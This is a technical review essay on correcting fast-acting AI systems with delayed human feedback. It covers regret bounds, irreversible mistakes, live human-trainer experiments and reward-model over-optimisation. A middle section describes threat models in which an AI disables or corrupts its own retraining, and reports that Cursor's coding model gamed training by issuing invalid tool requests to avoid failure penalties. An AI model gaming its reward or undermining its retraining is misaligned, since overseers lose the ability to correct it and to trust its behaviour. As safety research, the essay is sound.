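Suppose a system takes *a* actions per day, feedback takes *L* days to change the policy, and the deployment lasts *W* days. The feedback delay is then *k* = *aL* actions, and the deployment includes *T* = *aW* actions. A faster system takes more actions both in total and before any correction arrives.

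The following table is only an illustration. It assumes a one-day delay, a one-year deployment and ρ = 1, and it omits constant factors, as the theory does. The greatest possible loss is then T, or one unit per action.

| Actions a day | Delay k | Decisions T | k√T as a share of possible loss | √(kT) as a share of possible loss | √(kT) in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 36,500 | 52% | 5.2% | 1,910 |
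| 1,000 | 1,000 | 365,000 | 166% | 5.2% | 19,105 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,650,000 | 523% | 5.2% | 191,050 |

Under Christiano's k√T, the share is L√(a/W). It passes 100% at 365 actions a day, and above that speed the bound no longer rules anything out. But this bound is looser than it needs to be, so it doesn't show that correcting a fast system a day later can't guarantee its behaviour. Under the tighter bound, √(kT), the share is √(L/W), which doesn't depend on speed. The loss is equivalent to about 19 days of the worst possible behaviour in the year, whether the system takes 100 actions a day or 10,000.

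The total loss can grow even when the share lost stays constant. If the system that takes 10,000 actions a day serves 100 times as many customers as the one that takes 100, it does 100 times as much harm. But if it does the same work in 100 times as many steps, each step presumably matters about a hundredth as much. Then ρ falls to 0.01 and the total loss stays the same under the tighter bound, though it would still grow tenfold under the looser one. So under the tighter bound, the loss scales with how much value depends on the system each day, and the number of actions is a poor guide to that.

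The loss falls only with the square root of the delay. Cutting the delay from a day to six hours halves the share to 2.6%, while a delay of 90 days raises it to 50%. Some developers already retrain within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses. Users give feedback within an hour of a suggested edit, and Cursor can release a retrained model as often as every five hours. But Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in only every few hours, or less often, as the model takes on longer tasks.

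A more favourable assumption about the losses changes these figures only a little. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and Zhang, 2025) reviews results for "strongly convex" losses, where the bowl curves upwards steeply enough in every direction. With a fixed delay, regret for these losses is on the order of k ln T. In the example, that comes to 2.9% of the possible loss at 100 actions a day and 4.1% at 10,000. The advantage would be larger in a longer deployment.

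### When people judge only some of the actions

The table assumes that people judge every action, which is unrealistic at 10,000 actions a day. Suppose instead that a reviewer judges J actions a day, however fast the system is. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, worked out the regret of a learner that can wait for feedback on only C actions at once. With J judgments a day and a delay of L days, C is JL. For a fast system choosing among K options, their formula then gives a lost share of about

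√(K/(JW) + L ln K/W)

Speed cancels out here too. The first term comes from having few judgments, and the second from having them late. With two options and a one-day delay, the share is 4.4% with 160 judgments a day and only 8.6% with one. With 1,000 options, it is 19% with 160 judgments a day, and there is no guarantee with one.

This optimism depends on ρ. A kind of action that occurs once in 10,000 times can add at most 0.01% to the lost share, so the formula's result barely changes if the reviewer never sees one. That is fine for a rare spelling mistake, but not for a rare security hole that does more harm than all the ordinary mistakes together.

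Which actions the reviewer judges also matters. A reviewer who works through the actions in order, at 160 a day, will spend the whole year on those from the first six days. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy's 2026 bound uses the square root of the total delay over all actions, and here the bound is about 70% of the possible loss. Judging a sample of recent actions takes the same effort and keeps the feedback relevant to the current policy.

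### Mistakes that retraining cannot undo

A system can learn by correction only if it can recover from its mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without trying one.

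Some definitions of regret miss the failure. If they compare the agent with a reference policy that starts from the agent's current situation, an agent in Hell has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. Christiano's definition instead counts all the value destroyed by the fatal action as regret for that action. But then ρ is as large as everything at stake, so the bound is useless.

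Speed is more dangerous when mistakes are irreversible, because a human judgment that arrives after the first disaster is too late to prevent it. If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 3.6% at 100 actions a day and 97% at 10,000 actions a day.

An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by asking for help before it acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. In general, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the agent can ask about a shrinking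 fraction of cases while the total risk it adds to the mentor's own falls towards zero.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that also have to earn rewards, but learning may be very slow. The agents' regret after T actions grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the share of reward lost after a year at 10,000 actions a day would be 2.3% with one dimension and about 50% with ten. The agent also has to wait for each answer, and a person's reaction time alone may be too long for a system that acts many times a second.

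Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that about 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents using the company's models appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and it could not see what happened outside the recorded exchanges. The sample covers only late 2025 and early 2026.

At that rate, an agent taking 10,000 actions a day would take 80 irreversible ones before the first day's feedback arrived. Most might do little harm, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. But we can infer little from the average about the few agents that move money, handle medical records or change live software.

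### Interference with the training process

Retraining also fails if the system can prevent or distort it. The low-stakes setting assumes that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. Buhl and colleagues list ways this assumption might fail even in their closed data centre. The agent might disable its own retraining or interfere with the resets, or training might give it new abilities that let it cause serious harm in fewer steps. They think the low-stakes claim probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, though it might hold for earlier systems that help with safety research.

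A milder form of interference has already happened without any takeover. Cursor's developers used to discard training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. The developers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. The delay was short, but until the fix, the model's behaviour determined which of its mistakes could produce feedback.

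### Moving targets

All the bounds so far compare the system with one fixed policy. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026) gives a bound for the case where the best policy changes during the deployment and the system has to keep up with it. Regret then also depends on how far the best policy moves in total. If that distance is ten times the width of the range of policies, regret is about 3.3 times as large. In the earlier example, the lost share would rise from 5.2% to about 17%.

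The bound applies to any stretch of the deployment, including short ones in which behavior can be much worse than the yearly average. For a single week with a one-day delay and a fixed best policy, √(L/W) is 38%. A system could therefore behave badly for much of the week after a sudden change and still meet its target for the year.

Keeping up also requires a network that can still learn after long training. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on thousands of small tasks in a row. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model. They also trained a simulated ant-like robot with PPO, an algorithm that developers have used for RLHF. The robot walked well until the floor's friction first changed, then did worse with each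 change. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about three million steps.

These failures are evidence against Christiano's impression that the experiments known in 2021 broadly fitted the theory. To prevent them, Dohare and colleagues reset a tiny fraction of the networks' least-used units throughout training, which kept the networks learning. In some tests, penalizing large weights was enough.

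Language models may be more robust to plasticity loss. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, five billion tokens at a time. After each full rotation, they tested how efficiently a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. The smallest models got worse at this after the first rotation, while a model with 83 million parameters got worse only after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. Larger models lasted longer, but the gain was less than proportional to the increase in size.

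A round of human feedback involves far less text than that, so this problem is unlikely to stop a developer from correcting a large model a few more times. Liu and Mou (2026) also found on four benchmarks that networks handle gradual change more easily than abrupt switches like those in these experiments (*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*). If a network does stop learning, the developer can train a new one on the old and new data together, but that takes longer, and the extra time adds to L.

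### Outcomes that take years

Some consequences appear too late for any retraining schedule to take them into account. If an outcome takes two years to appear and the deployment lasts one, feedback on that outcome cannot change the system's behaviour during the deployment. Faster computers and more evaluators do not help, because they do not make the outcome appear sooner.

The 2026 method of Ryabchenko and colleagues can limit the harm from a few exceptionally slow judgments by skipping them and counting each of those actions as a complete loss. If it does this for 1% of actions, the lost share rises by at most about one percentage point. This calculation again assumes that slow outcomes matter no more than quick ones. For an AI system that advises on drug development or school policy, slow outcomes may be most of what people care about.

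The alternative is to ask evaluators now how they expect an action to turn out. This shortens the delay but lowers the quality of the feedback, because they must judge the action before seeing its outcome. Christiano's weaker standard, doing well in expectation, allows this tradeoff but does not improve the evaluators' predictions.

### Small steps that nobody understands

Even when no single decision matters much and retraining is prompt, the result can be a disaster. Christiano himself made this point about the low-stakes setting. In a world with so many safeguards that any major change to infrastructure or government has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, an AI system could not seize power in one move. But if people could not understand what it was doing, the situation could still get steadily worse. Evaluators would see each step in time to correct it but would not know that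 it needed correcting.

Buhl and colleagues include this kind of error in their version of the bound. If training leaves the system wrong in a fraction ε′ (epsilon prime) of cases, even when it has learned everything the feedback can teach it, the regret becomes

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Faster retraining lowers k and shrinks the first term. The second term does not contain k and grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

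To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error is the worst one available to the system. They ask how many bad actions the system would need to sabotage a research project, and whether it could take that many before the next reset. If errors can build up from one run to the next, the reset no longer limits the damage. With ε′ at 1%, a system taking 10,000 actions a day makes 36,500 errors in a year, whether the developer retrains it every day or every hour.

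## Experiments with people training fast-acting agents

Even a person who watches a system constantly gives late feedback, because seeing an action, judging it and pressing a key takes a fraction of a second. A system that acts many times a second will have taken other actions by then. Regret bounds for delayed feedback assume that each judgment is labeled with the action it concerns. A key press has no such label, so the system has to infer which action the person was reacting to.

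Researchers study this problem by having people watch an agent play a game or steer a robot and reward or punish it as it acts. They usually call these people trainers.

### Matching a reward to an action

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) described TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The trainer presses one key to approve of the agent's behavior and another to disapprove. A reward model learns from these key presses, not from the game's score, to predict how the trainer would respond to each possible action. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

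If the agent acts only every few seconds, a key press plainly refers to its latest action. At several actions a second, people cannot label each one separately, so TAMER divides the credit for a press among recent actions. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the trainer's reaction time. Each action's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the time since the action ended to the time since it began

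Here f is the probability density of reaction times. Knox and Stone set it to zero below 0.2 seconds, since people cannot respond faster than that. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose an agent acts ten times a second, and the trainer's reaction time is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 1.0 seconds. By the time a typical press arrives, after 0.6 seconds, the agent has begun six more actions. If it credited the latest action, it would be learning from praise meant for an earlier one. TAMER instead skips the two latest actions and divides the credit equally among the eight before them.

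If the trainer meant to reward the agent for braking, braking gets 12.5% of the credit and seven other actions share the rest. The agent cannot tell from one press which of the eight mattered. The next time the trainer rewards braking, the other seven actions will probably be different, so after many presses braking will have the most credit. But if the agent always turns left just after it brakes, it may never learn which of the two the trainer meant to reward. At 100 actions a second, 80 actions share the credit for each press and the intended one gets 1.25%. The agent then needs more presses to identify it, unless neighbouring actions are so similar that the difference hardly matters.

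TAMER did best in Tetris, where the agent made less than one move a second. Trainers could respond to each move, so TAMER didn't have to spread credit for their feedback across several moves. Nine people trained agents that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. A program that learned from the score took about 120 games to reach 50 lines per game. The best programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

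Mountain Car was a better test of credit spreading. In this game, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone spread the credit for each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, or about three actions. On average, agents with human trainers beat a standard learning algorithm for the first five attempts, and then the algorithm caught up. Knox and Stone did not test TAMER without credit spreading in this game, so the result does not show how much the spreading helped.

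### Why TAMER ignores later consequences

TAMER considers only the reward it expects for the next action, whereas a standard reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise its total reward. Its designers reasoned that an attentive trainer has already thought about an action's consequences, so the trainer's key press reflects them too.

There is also a practical reason, which Knox and Stone (2014) explored in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*: people tend to give agents more praise than criticism. Of 46 trainers in two earlier experiments, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of them were training Tetris agents that could not clear even ten lines a game.

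An agent that plans ahead can exploit this generosity by going in circles. If it values a reward one step later at 99% of an immediate one, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. A direct route that earns 1 per step for ten steps is worth less than 10, because the game ends at the goal and the agent receives no more praise.

Knox and Stone used the reward models of 19 Mountain Car trainers to train agents that looked further ahead. When the agents valued all future reward equally, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. When the agents discounted future reward by 1% per step, 18 models did. The trainers had originally taught short-sighted agents and might have rewarded far-sighted ones differently, so the researchers also had online workers train agents with different degrees of foresight in a small maze. Success still fell as the agents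 looked further ahead.

An agent that ignores future reward avoids the loops, but its trainer has to micromanage it. The reward model learns which moves the trainer approves of but not the goal they serve, so it may be little help when a familiar route is blocked. When the maze was changed to send the agent back to the start after each success, circling no longer had the same advantage, and far-sighted learning worked. These far-sighted agents also coped better with changes to the maze.

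### Learning from screen images

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's simple reward model with a neural network that learns from screen images. The researchers tested it on the Atari game Bowling, at about 20 time steps a second. The agent's input was two consecutive screens with 51,200 pixels in total, far too many for the network to learn to interpret from a trainer's few hundred key presses. They therefore first trained part of the network, without human feedback, to compress the screens into 100 numbers. The trainer's feedback then only had to teach the small remaining part to predict rewards from those numbers.

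Trainers gave about one signal every 25 time steps, or roughly 720 in a 15-minute session. Warnell and colleagues assumed that a signal could refer to anything the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. Each signal therefore applied to about 76 steps, and each step typically fell within the range of three signals. To speed up learning, the software stored all the signals and trained on a sample of them every ten steps.

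Nine people each practised for ten minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images, and neither did two standard algorithms trained on the game score for 15 minutes.

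These trainers didn't have to judge as quickly as the rate of 20 steps a second suggests. In Bowling, the player moves into position, releases the ball and can make it spin once, so only a few decisions per ball matter. A four-second window is probably precise enough for that, but might not be for a game in which every step matters.

### When the agent ignores the delay

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tried to model trainers more realistically. Their model trainer can only signal "good" or "bad", often responds late, misses some actions and eventually stops giving feedback. In the main experiments a program played this role, so the researchers could run each condition 30 times. It signaled "good" for moves that brought the agent closer to its goal and "bad" for the rest. Its signals came immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% and two steps late 10%.

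An agent that always credits its latest action will therefore attach 70% of these signals to the wrong action. If a bad move follows a good one, praise for the good move can reinforce the bad one. In an eight-by-eight maze, adding the signals to the game's own reward improved learning when there was no delay. With the delay, the agent did about as well as one with no human feedback, although Arakawa and colleagues write that ignoring the delay can have "totally 'negative' effects".

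The proposed method, DQN-TAMER, predicts the trainer's signals and the game's reward separately, then chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two. It spreads each signal evenly over three steps, and it outperformed the other methods even though the true delays were not distributed that way. The weight on the trainer's signals shrinks over time. When the trainer stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes, an agent that relied only on human feedback stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the game's reward.

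This is a good way to speed up learning when the environment already rewards the right goal. It is less useful for value learning, where human feedback is often the only evidence of what the goal is.

### Continuous ratings

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, recruited 50 people, far more than earlier studies of live training had. The participants had no knowledge of the tasks or the algorithms. They rated the agent continuously for ten minutes by moving a mouse over a scale instead of pressing keys. To allow for reaction time, the software shifted all the ratings back by a fixed two seconds for a version of Bowling and one second for two maze games, in which the agent had to find a treasure or catch a moving opponent. The researchers chose these values by trying the tasks themselves.

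GUIDE added the trainer's ratings to the game's own reward. Meanwhile, a second network learned to imitate the ratings, then replaced the trainer for another ten minutes.

In the maze games, GUIDE's agents had success rates up to 30% higher than the same algorithm without human ratings, and they matched that algorithm's performance in half the time. In Bowling, the ratings made little difference. GUIDE also beat an updated Deep TAMER by a wide margin in the maze games, but Deep TAMER learned only from human feedback, so part of the gap may come from GUIDE's use of the game's own reward.

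Trainers who did well on a set of cognitive tests generally produced better agents. In the game with a moving opponent, agents also did better if their trainers had quick reflexes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when trainers responded faster, their ratings were matched more closely to the actions they were judging. If so, using a single fixed delay to match ratings to actions puts slower trainers at a disadvantage.

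### Trainers' standards change

Even when the delay is estimated correctly, people may rate the same action differently at different times. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour, and in the final round every dog took the same safe but indirect route.

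Workers rated each of the dog's steps from −50 to 50. They gave the same first step an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the forbidden squares, −18.3 if it had already been taking the indirect route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route. They were apparently judging whether the dog had improved.

TAMER treats a rating as a fixed measure of how good an action is, so it can unlearn good behaviour when trainers come to expect that behaviour and rate it less highly. MacGlashan and colleagues' alternative, COACH, takes a rating to mean how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. They used it to teach five behaviours to a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. Human feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, by which time the robot has made about 6 to 24 more decisions. COACH applied each rating to the decision made a fixed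 number of steps earlier, and gave smaller shares of it to the decisions before that.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found similar inconsistency in GUIDE's data, where trainers gave nearly identical behaviour very different ratings at different times. They assumed a trainer's standards change little within five seconds, so they compared only ratings from the same five-second period. Ten ratings give 45 such comparisons, which can train a reward model in the usual way.

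For the 15 trainers with the best cognitive test scores, this produced better agents than GUIDE in all three games once the trainers had left. Across all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. The best method trained a separate reward model for each person and had all 50 models vote on every comparison. In both maze games, its agents outperformed agents trained on a reward that experts had designed. But it needed 50 people to rate for ten minutes each, which is more than eight hours of human attention per game.

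### Late corrections

Some feedback is late because people choose to wait. A person supervising a self-driving car can take the wheel when it makes a mistake, and the car can learn from what the person does next. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) observed that their human experts sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover. They expect people to wait longer as a system improves and earns their trust. If the person takes over just before the car hits a tree, the car may learn how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the road.

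Zhu and colleagues trained one simulated humanoid robot on early corrections and another on the same number of late corrections, with a program as the expert. The robot trained on late corrections earned about 20% less reward, and its runs failed about three times as often.

Recording how late each correction was can recover some of this loss. In a highway simulation, human experts rated the lateness of each of their interventions from 1 to 4. A new method used these ratings to identify which earlier actions the car should avoid. With this method, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for a standard method that ignored the delay. The new method also learned from extra driving without human supervision, and without that data the rate was 50%. The improvement was smaller on two other road layouts.

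### Comparing recorded clips

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem of reaction time by asking people to compare pairs of recorded clips, so each choice applied to the clips shown, however long it took. The reward model still has to infer which moments in a clip mattered. In the Atari experiments, a clip contained 25 time steps and lasted 1.7 seconds. On the robot tasks, comparing clips worked much better than comparing single frames. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, so the researchers tried to use the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of their time working out what was happening.

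With recordings, the agent can also practise while nobody is watching. On Atari, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million in a training run. Watching the whole run live, at 15 steps a second, would take a person more than 900 hours.

With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. Human comparisons often worked about as well as a set 40% smaller from a program that knew the score. But in the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and their agent did better than one trained on the score by a comparable algorithm. The researchers also taught behaviours that had no score. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and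 an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300.

A live trainer responds to the agent's current behaviour, but recorded comparisons can go out of date, as they did in the Pong test when all the labels were collected at the start. In the main Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons before training and the rest at a gradually decreasing rate. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 so that new behaviour had enough influence on it.

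The clip method also needs a safe place for the agent to practise. Warnell and colleagues note that it used on the order of ten million simulated steps while people gave feedback, whereas Deep TAMER learned Bowling from a few thousand steps of live play. A physical robot may not have a good simulator, and its mistakes during practice can cause damage.

### Tasks that people can judge by watching

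These experiments show that people can train agents that act faster than people can react, at least in games and simple robot tasks where a person watching can tell good behaviour from bad. Researchers sometimes changed the task to make this possible. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for using too much force at a robot's joints, because people cannot see it in a video. They also told contractors what to look for and asked them to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging the agent's play.

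Similarly, Knox and Stone told their trainers to aim for the highest score. Most of these results therefore measure how well people can pass on a goal the researchers had already chosen, which is easier than finding out what people want. The one-legged running and backflip experiments are closer to finding out what people want, but the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results by eye.

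Short clips can be hard to judge, even in games. Agents trained on human comparisons of clips failed to complete the first level of Qbert, although agents trained on labels from the true score eventually did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the clips may have confused people. A better estimate of people's reaction time would not fix this problem or help with the tasks Knox and Stone left to future work, in which the agent's behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late.

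## Experiments with a small number of expert judgments

An experienced editor takes many minutes to judge a short story, as does an experienced researcher judging a plan for an experiment. A language model may write 100,000 stories or plans during training, so a reward model has to score most of them. The language model learns what the expert wants only for as long as those scores can be trusted.

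### How training goes past the useful point

A policy trained against a reward model for long enough usually starts to earn higher scores for worse work. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the judge's comparisons. They then either trained a policy against a small reward model or used best-of-n sampling, generating n answers and keeping the one that the small model scored highest.

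With both methods, true quality first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's scores kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. True quality R then followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n quality peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Halving β doubles both the peak quality and the distance d at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

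Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length even when it no longer helps. Random errors in the reward model would make quality improve more slowly than the scores suggest, but would not normally make it fall.

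Larger reward models had a lower β, so policies could train against them for longer. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but collecting four times as many helped substantially.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

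Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The reasoning treats training as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of ten draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is only about 3.2 above it. More comparisons let the developer pick reliably from a larger set, but the best item in a larger set is only slightly better. Under the formula, ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence before stopping, and going further risks over-optimisation.

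Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter judge model. For their smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57% for a straight line. The plain logarithm of M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but returns clearly diminish fast. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

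The theory assumes that the developer picks the comparisons without knowing anything about how good the answers are. It does not cover judgments that the developer collects during training, in response to what the policy has started to do.

### Training on an expert's written criticism

Ye and Benton collected judgments this way but asked for written criticism instead of a bare choice. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to write 1,000-word short stories. They also trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to plan the best first experiment for a given proposal in alignment research. The proposals came from past participants in two research training programmes.

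A stronger model stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. This expert model wrote a detailed critique of each piece, then scored it out of 100. The reward model, another copy of the model in training, had to learn to grade as the expert did.

To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first let the expert score everything. This took on the order of 100,000 judgments and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured each cheaper method by the "performance gap recovered":

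(score reached − starting score) / (score when the expert judges everything − starting score)

Recovering 35% of the gap therefore means an improvement of about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans.

The least resource-intensive version of the method keeps the reward model's weights fixed and changes only its instructions. The strong model reads ten of the expert's critiques, along with the reward model's own attempts at grading, and writes a marking guide. It does this 10 or 20 times, and the three guides that produce grades closest to the expert's on 800 to 960 test pieces are used together to provide the reward. Every 50 training steps, the expert scores 100 new pieces. If the average score has dropped by more than one standard deviation, training stops, the expert criticises a batch of the policy's latest work, and the strong model writes new guides.

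The expert spent most of their effort checking for over-optimisation and choosing between guides, and very little on the critiques behind each guide. The checks were necessary because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

In the other version, the reward model's weights change too, as it trains to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. It gets a large batch of them at the start and a smaller one every few hundred steps.

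| Method | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with the expert's instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated marking guides | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

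The marking guides did no better than the simple baseline for research plans. They helped for stories, but almost all of the gain came before the second set of guides. Ye and Benton suggest that a reward model's judgment becomes harder to correct through its instructions once the policy has trained against it.

Fine-tuning worked much better but needed thousands of critiques before it helped. With only a few, the story reward model matched the expert's judgments less closely than before fine-tuning. The lightest schedule for stories used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 for each update, or 7,500 with three updates. At 15 minutes per story, a human editor would need 1,875 hours, about a year's work. The heaviest schedule, with 20,000 critiques at the start and 10,000 for each update, would take more than six years.

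The expert's written critiques mattered a great deal. When a reward model for stories learned from the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the heaviest schedule, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. A reward model that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that had both. Critiques probably helped because they identify which features made a story weak, which the reward model would otherwise have to infer from the scores. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, but the difference between using scores alone and using critiques was large.

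### Collecting feedback in rounds

Ye and Benton also took reward models from different stages of the fine-tuning experiment and used each to train a story-writing policy from scratch. The reward models from the second and third rounds led to full recovery, but the one from the first round, which was trained only on critiques of the starting model's stories, did not. The later reward models were also trained on more critiques in total, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

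Gao and colleagues had predicted that collecting feedback repeatedly would help. If a policy covers a total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula gives an extra improvement of βd log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues had not tested.

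Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, collecting comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third. The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the original model every round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. New feedback may therefore not fix an over-optimised policy, and the developer may have to discard that policy and keep only the feedback.

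Very short rounds may avoid much of this. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) updated both the reward model and a policy with 9 billion parameters after every 64 choices. In earlier attempts at such frequent updating, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to every reward signal prevented the collapse. Combined with a method for selecting which answers to compare, this approach needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a policy trained on 200,000 choices about the starting model's answers.

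Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that with a million choices their method would match a billion collected by the older method. This is a guess from fitted curves, since they tested only up to about 200,000 choices. They did measure a tenfold reduction in the choices needed, but against a method that never updates its data. The reduction would presumably be smaller for developers who already collect feedback in batches.

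### Choosing which cases to judge

When experts can judge only a few cases, it may help to choose the most informative ones. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues found, both in theory and in simulations, that choosing comparisons carefully reduces the number a learner needs. Results for language models are mixed.

Ye and Benton tried two ways of choosing stories for the expert to critique. One picked the stories that the reward model graded least consistently over ten attempts, and the other picked those on which the model disagreed most with the expert. Neither produced a reward model that agreed with the expert more than choosing stories at random did. They tested this only for the methods that change the reward model's instructions, which can use just five or ten critiques at a time, so careful selection might still help with fine-tuning.

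*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained to be harmless, helpful and good at following instructions. The selection method made each cycle of questions and updates take about 20 times as long, with little or no gain in how often judges preferred the trained model. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when the comparisons were random. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers vary enough for it to learn most of what it needs from a random sample.

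With very few labels, the usual measures of an example's usefulness may be wrong. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues, 2026), neither the informativeness nor the diversity of the training examples correlated with test set performance. The order of the examples and their interaction with what the model had learned in pretraining mattered more.

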